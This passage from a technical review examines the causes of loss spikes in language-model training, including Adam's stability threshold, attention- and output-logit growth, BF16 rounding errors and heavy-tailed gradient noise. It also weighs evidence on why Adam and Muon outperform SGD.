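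Normalizing the queries and keys, which keeps the attention logits small, prevented every divergence, even with 70% noise. The runs without this normalization had diverged despite a cap of 1.0 on the norm of the whole gradient. Large gradients may still have contributed to the divergences.

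## Which loss spikes have other causes?

In the experiments with random tokens, normalizing the queries and keys prevented every divergence without changing the text in each batch. Some runs may therefore fail because the model or the optimizer has reached a state in which any disturbance grows. An extreme gradient can trigger the failure, but an ordinary one would trigger it slightly later.

### Steps too large for the curvature

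A single weight θ with the loss ½λθ² is enough to show such a state. The constant λ is the curvature, the gradient is λθ, and one step of gradient descent gives

```
θ → (1 − η·λ) · θ
```

The weight approaches the minimum as long as ηλ is below 2. At 2.1, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves the weight 10% further away on the other side. After about 72 steps, its distance has grown a thousandfold and the loss a millionfold, without any random sampling. If noise provides the initial distance, the size of the noise mainly affects when the loss spikes. With an initial distance 100 times larger, the loss reaches the same height only 48 steps sooner.

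Adam moves this threshold in two ways. An overshooting weight receives gradients of alternating sign, which largely cancel in the average m. At β1 = 0.9, m is then 19 times smaller than the current gradient, so the limit rises from 2 to 38. Adam also divides by √v, so the weight becomes unstable when

```
η·λ / √v  >  2·(1 + β1) / (1 − β1)  =  38
```

Training can therefore become unstable if v falls far enough, even when the learning rate and curvature are constant. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues propose this as the main cause of loss spikes under Adam. They ran Adam on the one-weight loss with λ = 1 at several learning rates, and η/√v reached about 38 just before every spike.

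### How v falls behind the gradient

As the loss falls, the gradients shrink and v shrinks with them. Because v rises only when the squared gradient exceeds it, a gradient that has shrunk far below √v can grow for many steps while v keeps falling.

In one run with β2 = 0.99, Adam crossed the threshold at step 782. The gradient then grew, but √v kept falling by about 0.5% per step. v did not start to rise until step 845, which made the updates smaller and let the loss recover. With β1 = 0.6 and β2 = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated without a spike.

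Lowering the learning rate over time may not help. For the one-weight loss without momentum, Bai and colleagues prove that Adam still crosses the threshold when the learning rate falls as a power of the step number with an exponent below 1, provided β2 is close enough to 1. The learning rate then falls more slowly than v, which falls geometrically.

In a model with many weights, the gradient may have only a small component along the unstable direction, so the loss can keep falling for a while. The study therefore measures the curvature along the gradient, adjusted for √v and momentum. In a small network, the largest curvature in any direction exceeded the threshold at ten points in training. The loss spiked only seven times, each time when the curvature along the gradient also exceeded the threshold.

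They then looked for the same pattern in two transformers. The first had 8 layers and about 10 million parameters, and was trained with β2 = 0.999 on synthetic reasoning problems. Its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and the attention value matrices shrank to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. This is so close to β2 that the squared gradients must have been only about 0.3% of v.

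Random batches made the curvature measurements noisy, so the smallest of three consecutive values was used instead. This measure matched all seven spikes, but it includes the value from the next step, so it can only be used to diagnose a spike one step late, not to forecast it. Lowering β2 to 0.9 suppressed the spikes.

The other transformer had 187 million parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of SlimPajama. With β2 = 0.999, its loss spiked several times. Around one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, the gradients in some layers became small before the curvature along the gradient exceeded the threshold. Lower values of β2 consistently made spikes less frequent.

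Lowering β2 makes v respond faster, but it also reduces how far one huge gradient moves a weight, so the effect of β2 does not by itself favour lagging values of v over extreme gradients as the cause of a spike. The order of events is better evidence. If lagging values of v are the cause, unusually small gradients should come before the spike, with v falling to about β2 times its previous value at each step.

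Gradient noise may even protect against this instability, because v averages the squares of noisy gradients. v can collapse in a layer only if the noise there shrinks along with the true gradient. Most of the curvature measurements used full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, so they may overstate how easily v collapses in pretraining. A long averaging window for v also cannot explain the spikes in *K2-Horizon*, where the window was only about 20 steps.

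*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) summarizes work by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who found that curvature tends to rise during training until training reaches the stability threshold. When β2 is large, the curvature then falls, and the loss spikes along the way. When β2 is small, v adjusts instead, and the loss doesn't spike.

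To test whether these spikes require gradient noise, researchers could save the weights and optimizer state when the curvature crosses the stability threshold, then continue training with gradients averaged over many batches. If the loss still spikes, an extreme gradient isn't necessary. A second run from the same point could use the original batches but raise the optimizer's second-moment estimate, v, to a normal level. If the loss then stays smooth, the low v caused the spike.

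### Sampling without outliers

Random sampling can also make training unstable when full-batch steps would be stable. In Gess and Heydecker's linear network, a step on input s multiplies the prediction by 1 − ηλs², so a single step can enlarge the prediction once ηλs² exceeds 2 for the largest input. Full-batch descent becomes unstable only when ηλ times the average of s² exceeds 2.

In one of their examples, the learning rate is 0.3 and λ = 4/3. The input is 1 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%. Full-batch descent multiplies the prediction by −0.68 at each step, so it shrinks. With one random example per step, the factor is either 0.6 or −2.6. The average logarithm of the factor's size is 0.076, so the prediction typically grows tenfold every 30 steps and a large spike is almost certain.

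Sampling can also make spikes less likely. In another example, full-batch descent multiplies the prediction by about −1.24 and always spikes. Training on random examples shrinks the prediction on average, so a large spike happens only by chance. Higher curvature does not always make spikes more likely, because it can bring the factor for some common input closer to zero.

In the first example, gradient noise causes the spike, but a heavy tail does not, because the input takes only two values and the larger one occurs in 40% of steps. The results cover only plain SGD with a batch size of 1, so they may not apply to Adam or large batches. Still, they show that removing noise and removing outliers test different things. If averaging over many examples stops a spike, sampling noise was necessary. The tail matters only if limiting just the rare extreme gradients also stops the spike.

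### Growing attention logits

The attention logit for two tokens is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, divided by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. Each vector is the product of a weight matrix and a token's activations. If training doubles both matrices, the logits quadruple. Softmax turns a difference of 10 between two logits into a ratio of about 22,000 between their attention weights, so large logits make each token attend almost entirely to one other token.

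Engineers first saw attention logits explode in very large models. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in small models by raising the learning rate. They trained GPT-2-style models on C4 at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without a remedy, the logits exploded and the loss diverged at high learning rates. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones.

They also predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 after 2,000 steps had diverged. They fitted a curve to the largest logits in smaller models and used it to predict that the larger model would exceed that level. When they trained the model, it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

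This test doesn't show whether large logits cause the damage or only accompany it. To find out, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the queries and keys in a model with 10 million parameters to set the maximum logit. The loss got worse at a maximum of about 1,000, and at 10,000 the model did worse than one with no attention or feed-forward layers. Large logits are therefore harmful even when nothing else has gone wrong.

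Query-key normalization stops attention logits from growing with the size of the weights. It rescales every query and key to length √d before taking the dot product, so apart from a learned scaling factor, no logit can exceed √d, or about 11 for 128-dimensional vectors. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained stably even at a learning rate of 0.3.

*Kimi K2* describes a remedy for models in which this normalization is impractical because their attention layers store compressed keys and never compute the full keys during inference. In a trial of a 53-billion-parameter model trained with the Muon optimizer, the largest attention logits quickly passed 1,000. The developers rejected capping the logits directly because the dot products can keep growing before the cap is applied.

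Their method, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. After each update, it checks the largest logit S in every attention head. If S exceeds 100, QK-Clip multiplies that head's query and key matrices by √γ each, where γ = 100/S. The parts that encode word order need slightly different factors. For example, a logit of 400 gives γ = 0.25, so both matrices shrink by half and the same input would give a logit of 100.

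Only a few attention heads needed QK-Clip. In the full run, the largest attention logit rose to 100 early on, stayed there, and then fell to a stable range after about 30% of training. No matching full-scale run without QK-Clip exists, so it is uncertain how much QK-Clip contributed to the smooth loss curve.

Logit growth gives a clear warning because the largest attention logit rises well before the loss does. This steady growth doesn't seem to be caused by isolated extreme gradients. But once a head attends almost entirely to one token, an unusual batch might switch it to a different token and trigger a jump in the loss. To test this, researchers could copy a checkpoint with large logits, scale the logits down in the copy, and train both on the same batches. If only the original spikes, the batch may have triggered the spike but was not enough to cause it alone.

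Wortsman and colleagues note that their study concerns slow divergence rather than fast loss spikes. They found that larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate, and that adding depth increased this sensitivity faster than adding width. This bears on the claim that depth makes training unstable, but they did not measure the distribution of gradient noise. Doubling or quadrupling the batch size hardly changed the sensitivity, which suggests that noise was not the main limit. But if the noise had a tail index of 1.5, quadrupling the batch size would reduce it by only 37%, so the test could easily miss an effect of heavy tails.

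### Why Adam lets the output logits drift

Another instability affects the output logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from all drifting up or down by the same amount. In small models without weight decay, Wortsman and colleagues saw the logits become very negative late in training, and the loss then diverged.

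A common remedy, called z-loss, adds a small penalty to the loss:

```
Z       = Σ_i e^(z_i)
penalty = 0.0001 · (log Z)²
```

If log Z starts at 0 and every logit falls by 100, the ordinary loss does not change but the penalty rises to 1. In these experiments the penalty prevented the divergence.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* attributes the drift to Adam. The gradient for token i's row of the output matrix is (pᵢ − yᵢ)·h. The probabilities pᵢ and the targets yᵢ each sum to 1, so the rows' gradients sum to zero. Plain SGD, with or without momentum, therefore doesn't change the average row.

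Adam divides each row's gradient by its own √v, so the gradients no longer cancel across rows. Suppose the rows for three tokens have gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in one coordinate, and their √v values are 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The gradients sum to zero, but after the division they are −0.5, 1 and 2, which sum to 2.5. Since v depends strongly on how often a token occurs, the imbalance can persist for many steps and move the average row steadily in one direction.

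In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless. It adds the same amount to every logit at a given position, so the predictions and the loss stay the same. The gradient passed back to the earlier layers doesn't change either, because the average row's contribution to it is multiplied by the sum of pᵢ − yᵢ, which is zero.

### Rounding in the output layer

The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers grows with their size, and between 1,024 and 2,048 it is 8. Two logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, to −1,025 and −1,024, BF16 rounds them both to −1,024 and the probabilities become 50% each. Most software subtracts the largest logit before the softmax, but this cannot restore the lost difference.

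The researchers tested this in 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens, far more than usual for that size. They changed only the precision of the output layer. "Mixed" BF16, the standard choice, keeps the weights in 32-bit numbers (FP32) and rounds them to BF16 for each calculation. "Pure" BF16 stores the weights and optimizer averages in BF16 as well. The table gives the number of runs that diverged late in training.

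| Peak learning rate | FP32 | Mixed BF16 | Pure BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | – | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | – | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs stayed stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause the divergence. In the BF16 runs, the researchers also recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same activations. The difference between the BF16 and FP32 logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure.

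Replacing AdamW with momentum SGD only in the output layer prevented the drift, and the runs stayed stable even with mixed BF16. Adding the z-loss penalty or subtracting the average row after every step also worked. All three remedies kept the rounding error small. SGD needed its own learning rate and a momentum of 0.99, and with pure BF16 it ended with a noticeably higher loss than the other two.

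At a learning rate of 0.1, every BF16 run failed and no FP32 run did, although both groups used the same architecture, data source and optimizer. Heavy-tailed noise alone cannot explain the difference between these runs. An extreme gradient might still determine the exact step at which a BF16 run fails. Repeating the last stretch of training before a failure with many different batches would show how much that step varies.

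The failures are also divergences, not short spikes, and they came from unusual settings. Weight decay delays the problem, and these models were trained without it. A learning rate of 0.1 is about 700 times the peak rate of the largest K2-Horizon model, although the two models differ too much in size for a direct comparison of their rates. The researchers acknowledge that spikes at ordinary learning rates may have other causes.

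### Learnable gains and fast spikes

The same researchers studied fast spikes in models whose normalization layers lacked gains, the learned numbers by which most modern models multiply each rescaled coordinate. They compared five pairs of runs, using models with 162 million parameters. The runs in each pair used the same random seed and differed only in whether the model had gains. All five runs without gains had fast spikes, and all five with gains trained smoothly.

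In the runs without gains, the spikes came with sharp swings in the average output logit. Adding gains largely removed these swings, but it is unclear how. The remedies for logit drift also helped models without gains. The final validation losses below are for models with 404 million parameters.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.295 | diverged |
| AdamW, average row removed | 3.172 | diverged |
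| AdamW with z-loss | 3.161 | diverged |
| Momentum SGD | 3.186 | 3.167 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, z-loss did slightly better than momentum SGD. At 0.145 and above, momentum SGD did better, and it was the only one of the four that still worked at the highest rates.

These results change how to read the token masking and batch skipping experiments, because those used models without gains. Skipping the triggering batches only postponed the spikes, while a small change to the architecture removed them, so the batches were at most triggers. But missing gains can hardly explain most spikes in large runs, since gains are already common.

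### Large gradients produced by rounding

Rounding can also create extreme gradients directly. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. Training was stable for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than in an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention.

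To find the source of the large gradient, researchers froze the model after 33.6 billion training tokens and recomputed the gradients of the attention calculation in FP32 in only two of the 24 layers. This left the predictions and the loss bit-for-bit identical but reduced the model's gradient norm by a factor of more than 100, so almost all of the gradient had been numerical error.

The error has a similar origin to the one in the output layer. For each query, the gradients of the attention logits add up to zero, and this cancels any part that all the keys have in common. Rounding the gradients to BF16 leaves a small sum, which the keys then multiply. In a four-key example, every key has a first coordinate of 65,536, and the logit gradients are

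```
exact:    1 + 3/1024,  −1,  −3/1024,  0     sum = 0
rounded:  1,           −1,  −3/1024,  0     sum = −3/1024
```

The first coordinate of the query's gradient should be zero, but with the usual scaling of 1/8, it comes out as −3/1024 × 65,536 / 8 = −24.

Part of the error came from a known rounding problem in the forward calculation. Fixing it stopped the thousandfold growth, but the errors in the affected layers' query gradients were still larger than the gradients themselves. The attention logits in those layers reached 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 in the same model with accurate gradients. Restoring the zero sum after rounding kept the logits small and gave the same final loss as FP32 attention, but took 4.7% more time per step. Rounding errors can therefore cause logit growth as well as result from it.

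An extreme gradient caused by rounding error differs from gradient noise in the usual sense, because the choice of text does not explain its size. Averaging over a larger batch may not remove it, since rounding errors can share a direction across examples. A heavy tail measured in BF16 could therefore come partly from rounding error. Recomputing the largest gradients in FP32, with the same weights and batch, would show how much.

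### Separating the trigger from the cause

The restarts in *K2-Horizon* come close to the experiment that would settle the question for a real run. A rollback ended the first group of spikes. Four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably from a newly saved checkpoint, also ran smoothly past the point where the spikes had occurred. If the batches were the same throughout, a difference in the state of the model and optimizer explains why the spikes didn't recur.

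Before the rollback, one of six attempts had already got past the point where the others spiked. If it used the same checkpoint and batches as the other five, it could have differed from them only by tiny numerical differences, such as those that arise when parallel processors add numbers in a different order. That would fit a model so close to instability that a tiny disturbance is enough to cause a spike.

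The evidence still lacks a comparison of runs that start from the same vulnerable state but train on different text. A team could restart from the last checkpoint before a spike 20 times, with fresh batches each time. If nearly all the runs spike, the cause is the state rather than any particular gradient. If only a few spike, the batches matter, and the team could repeat those runs with the extreme gradients limited and everything else unchanged, to test whether those gradients caused the spikes. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 20 runs of 50 steps each would take about 34 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what its deepest rollback discarded.

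## Does heavy-tailed noise explain why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent?

If extreme gradients often disrupt training, optimizers that limit their influence should train language models faster. Researchers have tested this prediction more thoroughly than the link between heavy-tailed noise and loss spikes. They usually compare Adam with SGD. Adam does much better than SGD on transformers, but only slightly better, or even worse, on many image classifiers.

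Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, who had found heavy-tailed noise in BERT but not in a ResNet, proposed that the noise is one cause of this difference. An extreme gradient can throw SGD far off course, while an optimizer that adapts its step to the gradient limits the damage. They supported the idea with a short calculation. On the loss x²/2, the gradient is x plus some noise ξ, so one step of SGD gives

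```
x → (1 − η)·x − η·ξ
```

The expected square of the new x is at least η² times the expected square of the noise ξ. If the noise has infinite variance, x also has infinite variance after a single step, however small the learning rate η.

Even with infinite variance, x can still be close to the minimum most of the time, because the infinite variance comes from rare, huge excursions. If the noise has a finite moment of order 1.5, that moment of x stays bounded, and a lower learning rate brings x closer to zero. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues also reported that capping the gradient norm sped up SGD but didn't close the gap to Adam, so outliers in the norm explain at most part of Adam's advantage.

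### Training without noise

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested the hypothesis by removing the noise. They trained two transformers on small text collections (Penn Treebank and WikiText-2) and fine-tuned a third to answer questions. For each model, they increased the batch size roughly fourfold at a time until every training step used the whole dataset. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size and ran three random seeds.

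Adam beat SGD by a wide margin on all three language tasks even with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise and so no heavy tails. Its lead grew with the batch size. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was the only other source of randomness, and the trends held without it.

Larger batches also mean fewer steps, so the comparison needed similar numbers of steps. SGD followed nearly the same loss curve at most batch sizes, while Adam needed fewer steps as the noise fell. If noise had been slowing SGD, removing it should have helped SGD the most.

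Results from intermediate batch sizes alone would be weaker evidence, because larger batches reduce heavy-tailed noise only slowly. The full-batch runs avoid this problem because they have no gradient noise. Their main weakness is that full-batch training takes a lot of compute, so they cover only the early part of training, on small datasets and at a constant learning rate. They show that Adam can have a large advantage without noise, but heavy tails could still add to that advantage in small-batch training.

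### Why sign descent needs large batches

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues then looked for a simpler algorithm that behaves like Adam when there is no noise. Setting β1, β2 and ε to zero reduces Adam's update to g/√(g²), the sign of the gradient. This method, called sign descent, moves every weight by the same distance η at each step.

In full-batch training with momentum, sign descent closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam and beat Adam on some tasks. Dividing the whole gradient by its length, which changes the size of the step but not its direction, helped less. But with small batches, sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD. This is hard to reconcile with the heavy-tail hypothesis. Sign descent ignores how large an outlier is, and if that were its main advantage, it should do best against SGD with small batches, where the noise is greatest.

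Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, give a reason why it does not. Suppose a weight's true gradient is μ and the noise in one example's gradient is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The average sign over many batches of size B is then

```
erf( √(B/2) · μ/σ )
```

where the error function erf rises almost in a straight line from 0 before it levels off at 1. If μ is 1% of σ, the formula gives the following values.

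| Batch size | Chance of the right sign | Average step towards the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 0.008 η |
| 100 | 54% | 0.08 η |
| 10,000 | 84% | 0.68 η |

A hundredfold larger batch makes sign descent about ten times faster until the sign of the gradient estimate is nearly always right. SGD's average step is ημ at every batch size, which explains why its early progress depends mainly on the number of steps. The calculation uses Gaussian noise, so Adam's better use of large batches does not require heavy tails.

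### Rare words without noise

Adam's similarity to sign descent might explain why it outperforms SGD, but it doesn't explain which property of language makes the sign of the gradient more useful than the gradient itself. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, point to word frequencies. They trained GPT-2 Small on WikiText-103 and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. Adam made progress on all ten groups, while SGD made little or no progress on the rarest ones.

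A simplified loss shows how this can happen. Give each token k its own weight w_k and count its loss in proportion to its frequency π_k:

```
loss          = Σ_k π_k · ½·w_k²
SGD step:       w_k → (1 − η·π_k) · w_k
sign descent:   w_k → w_k − η·sign(w_k)
```

The most common token limits the learning rate, because its weight becomes unstable when η is above 2/π₁. At η = 1/π₁, under Zipf's law, each step multiplies the error for the token of rank k by 1 − 1/k. Halving the error therefore takes about 0.69k steps, or about 700 steps for rank 1,000 and 35,000 for rank 50,000. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those beyond rank 1,000 make up about a third of the text, so they matter for the average loss. Sign descent instead moves all the weights at the same speed.

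Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues also reproduced the problem with images. They took MNIST, which has ten digit classes of about 5,000 images each, and added roughly 10,000 artificial classes of five images each, marked by a barcode in the corner. Full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data from rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. A ResNet18 showed a similar gap on a subset of ImageNet with Zipf-like class frequencies, but not on a balanced subset. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss could improve SGD.

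Class imbalance may not be the only reason plain gradient descent does worse, and it is not always enough to cause the gap. If the inputs of different examples are nearly perpendicular, the model learns each example separately, and gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones.

This account may explain why heavy-tailed noise and a large lead for Adam appear in the same models, since rare tokens would cause both. Rare tokens produce outliers in the gradients of their own rows of the output matrix. These tokens also contribute little to the average gradient, which slows SGD even without noise.

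### Small batches favour SGD

Srećković and colleagues looked for settings in which SGD works. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on 1.3 billion tokens of SlimPajama with batches of 64, 256 and 1,024 sequences, tuning the learning rate and momentum. SGD with high momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 and fell further behind as the batch grew. SGD beat Adam in a 410-million-parameter model trained on about 8 billion tokens with batches of 8 sequences, and in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on about 14 billion tokens with batches of 16.

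The heavy-tail hypothesis predicts the opposite, because small batches give the noisiest gradients. These runs capped the gradient norm, which could have protected SGD from outliers, but in the 160-million-parameter model SGD did equally well without the cap at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, it diverged without the cap.

Srećković and colleagues think the result is also a problem for the word-frequency account, because the text is equally unbalanced at every batch size. At a batch size of 1,024, SGD was furthest behind on rare tokens, but at 64 it had no particular difficulty with them. The number of steps may explain the difference. For the same amount of text, a batch size of 64 allows about 40,000 steps and a batch size of 1,024 only 2,500. In the simplified loss above, 2,500 steps halve the error for only the 3,600 or so most common tokens, while 40,000 steps do so for all 50,000.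 This calculation overstates the effect, because smaller batches required lower learning rates. Still, the explanation fits Srećković and colleagues' finding that SGD could catch up at larger batch sizes with enough steps.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed causes of the gap between Adam and SGD across text, images, DNA and molecules in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimizers and capped the gradient norm at 1. The table gives SGD's final training loss relative to Adam's.

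| Model and data | Token or class frequencies | Batch size | SGD's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, web text | Zipf-like | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| GPT with convolutions instead of attention, web text | Zipf-like | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| GPT, human genome, 5 tokens | Nearly uniform | 256 | 11% higher |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K | Zipf-like | 256 | 12% lower |
| ResNet50, ImageNet-21K | Zipf-like | 1,024 | 13% lower |
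| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | Zipf-like | 1,024 | 16% higher |

Adam can beat SGD without unbalanced frequencies, as it did on the genome, and SGD still won on ImageNet-21K, which has them. Adam's lead didn't require attention either. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, and making three of those changes to ResNet50 turned SGD's 13% lead into a 12% lead for Adam.

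Word frequencies may still explain much of the gap between Adam and SGD on text. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues used Adam for only the output layer of the GPT model and SGD for everything else, the gap shrank by 69%. Differences in token frequency should matter most in that layer because it has one row per token.

In most of the settings tested, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam did better above a crossover batch size. The crossover depended on both the data and the architecture, and was largest for images. But Adam did better on the genome even at a batch size of 1, and SGD still did better with ResNet50 at 65,536. The amount of data was fixed, so smaller batches also meant more steps. SGD's advantage at the smallest batch sizes may be partly due to tuning, because Adam's results there improved when β1 and β2 could differ.

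Their theory compares convergence bounds for sign descent and for SGD with normalized gradients. It predicts a crossover for some loss landscapes, and for others it predicts that one method always stays ahead. Because the theory assumes noise with finite variance, a crossover is not evidence of heavy tails.

### Convergence rates for sign methods

Recent theory has revived the idea that newer optimizers succeed because they resist noise. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* proves convergence rates for SignSGD, Lion and Muon when the noise has only a finite moment of order p. SignSGD is sign descent on random batches, and the paper's version adds momentum. Lion also uses the sign of an average gradient but keeps a second average with different weights.

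The proof for SignSGD rests on a simple observation. If the sign for weight i is right, the step lowers the loss by about η|∇ᵢf|. If it is wrong, the loss rises by that amount, which is 2η|∇ᵢf| worse. But the sign can be wrong only if the error eᵢ in the averaged gradient is at least as large as |∇ᵢf|. Hence

```
expected change in loss ≤ −η·Σ|∇_i f| + 2η·Σ E|e_i| + (curvature term of order η²)
```

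The error appears only to the first power, so its expected size is finite whenever p is above 1. In the usual calculation for SGD, the curvature term contains the squared length of the noisy gradient, which has an infinite expected value if the noise has infinite variance. Momentum averages gradients over about 1/(1 − β) steps, which reduces the error at the same slow rate as averaging over a batch.

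After T steps, the average size of the gradient is at most of order

```
T^( −(p − 1)/(3p − 2) )
```

The bound shrinks as T^(−1/4) for p = 2 and as T^(−1/5) for p = 1.5. Halving it takes 16 times as many steps for p = 2 and 32 times as many for p = 1.5.

Sign methods share this exponent with two variants of SGD. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved it for SGD with a capped gradient norm, along with a lower bound showing that it is the best possible. SGD with normalized gradients achieves it too, but in the experiments in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, it did substantially worse than Lion and Muon. If resistance to outliers were the whole explanation, these three methods should have performed about equally well. In the theory, the remaining difference comes from geometry, meaning how the gradient, curvature and noise are spread over the weights.

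The theorem for SignSGD also requires a minimum batch size when the noise grows with the gradient. If the two grow in equal proportion (σ₁ = 1), the formula gives a minimum of about 8,200 samples at p = 2 and 740,000 at p = 1.5. The formula's constants are probably far too large, but the requirement is consistent with sign descent's poor results with small batches.

On the 124-million-parameter nanoGPT model, Lion was 1.07 times as fast as AdamW and Muon was 1.32 times as fast. The learning rates came from earlier recommendations, 0.001 for AdamW and Lion and 0.002 for Muon, and Lion's 7% advantage could easily depend on these choices. Muon's advantage is more convincing, but every run used the same data and batch size, so the comparison can't show whether Muon would lose its advantage if the noise had lighter tails.

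### Muon and the size of the matrix

Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, find a larger theoretical difference by counting how the number of samples depends on the size of a weight matrix. They measure progress by the nuclear norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its singular values. Let k be the smaller dimension of the matrix, Δ the initial excess loss, L the curvature and σ the size of the noise. To bring the nuclear norm below ε, Muon needs a number of samples of order

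```
k · (Δ·L / ε²) · (σ/ε)^(p/(p−1))
```

The known guarantee for Euclidean methods such as normalized SGD has no factor k, but it bounds the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared singular values. The nuclear norm can be √k times larger, so a Euclidean method must bring the Frobenius norm below ε/√k to guarantee a nuclear norm below ε. At p = 1.5 the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵, so this tighter target multiplies the number of samples by k^2.5. Hübler and colleagues give the example of a matrix with k = 10,000.

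| Moment order p | Dimension factor, Muon | Dimension factor, Euclidean methods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| 1.5 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 1.2 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² |

The advantage is already ten-thousandfold at p = 2, where the variance is finite. At p = 1.5 it is millionfold, which is only 100 times larger.

These are also worst-case guarantees, so they don't establish that normalized SGD needs a million times as many samples as Muon on a language model's loss. Hübler and colleagues prove that no method using only gradients can improve on Muon's dependence on k for every possible loss. The full factor of √k applies only if all singular values of the gradient are equal. If a few dominate, the two norms are close and most of normalized SGD's disadvantage disappears.

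The two guarantees also measure the noise differently. Muon's σ uses the nuclear norm, which makes it larger than the Frobenius value. In a 70-million-parameter model, the ratio could have been as high as about 22.5 but was much lower. Still, σ is cubed in the formula when p = 1.5, so even a ratio of 5 would multiply Muon's σ term by 125.

### Experiments with different step shapes

Hübler and colleagues trained the same 70-million-parameter model on 1.4 billion tokens of educational web text with a family of optimizers. Each optimizer limits a different norm of the step's singular values, and a number r sets the norm. With r = 2 the step is a normalized gradient, and with r = ∞ it is Muon's step. For values of r in between, each singular value s of the averaged gradient becomes proportional to s^(1/(r−1)). The middle column shows how each optimizer changes two singular values that start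 at a ratio of 100 to 1.

| r | Ratio of the two in the step | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the largest remains | 88.89 |
| 2 | 100 | 40.18 |
| 3 | 10 | 34.51 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 33.54 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 33.02 |
| ∞ (Muon) | 1 | 33.34 |

They tuned the learning rate for each r and used three random seeds. Their theory predicts that performance improves until r reaches about p/(p − 1), then levels off or declines. They see a plateau from r = 3 and conclude that the results are consistent with p of about 1.5. However, perplexity fell by another 1.5 between r = 3 and r = 8, far more than it varied between seeds. If the plateau starts at r = 4 instead, the same rule gives p = 1.33. The experiment is a weak test of the prediction because it does not measure the tail separately.

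Heavy-tailed noise could plausibly contribute to this pattern. If one bad token adds a direction with a huge singular value to the momentum, a normalized gradient step goes almost entirely in that direction, while Muon's step still makes progress in all the others. But Muon would also help if the true gradient were much larger in some directions than in others and the smaller directions were useful, just as Adam benefits from the smaller gradients of rare tokens. Repeating the comparison with much larger batches would help distinguish these explanations. If r = 2 still lagged far behind with almost no noise, noise could not be the main reason for the gap.

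*On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* comes closer to such a test because it varies how heavy the tail is. It compares Adam with Magma, a method that randomly skips half of the updates to blocks of weights and shrinks updates when the gradient is poorly aligned with the momentum. In a simplified linear transformer, the two did about equally well on Gaussian inputs, but Magma did much better on heavy-tailed ones. However, heavy-tailed inputs change the curvature of the loss as well as the gradient noise. A cleaner experiment would keep the data fixed and add artificial noise with different tails but the same typical size.

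### Faster training and loss spikes

None of these studies measures whether an optimizer that resists heavy-tailed noise has fewer loss spikes. They compare training speed or final loss, and a model can have several spikes and still finish with a good loss.

The convergence theorems bound the average size of the gradient over the whole run. A short spike barely affects this average. If the gradient were 100 times its usual size for 10 steps out of 100,000, the average would rise by only 1%. Muon's guarantee is therefore compatible with the spikes in the Muon-trained *DeepSeek-V4*.

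## Which kinds of clipping work against heavy-tailed noise?

Clipping shrinks any gradient that exceeds a threshold τ before the optimizer uses it. Engineers first used it for recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model whose gradients tended to explode, and many large training runs now cap the norm of the whole gradient. A cap also limits the damage from instabilities unrelated to noise, so the popularity of clipping is not evidence of heavy tails.

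### Trading variance for bias

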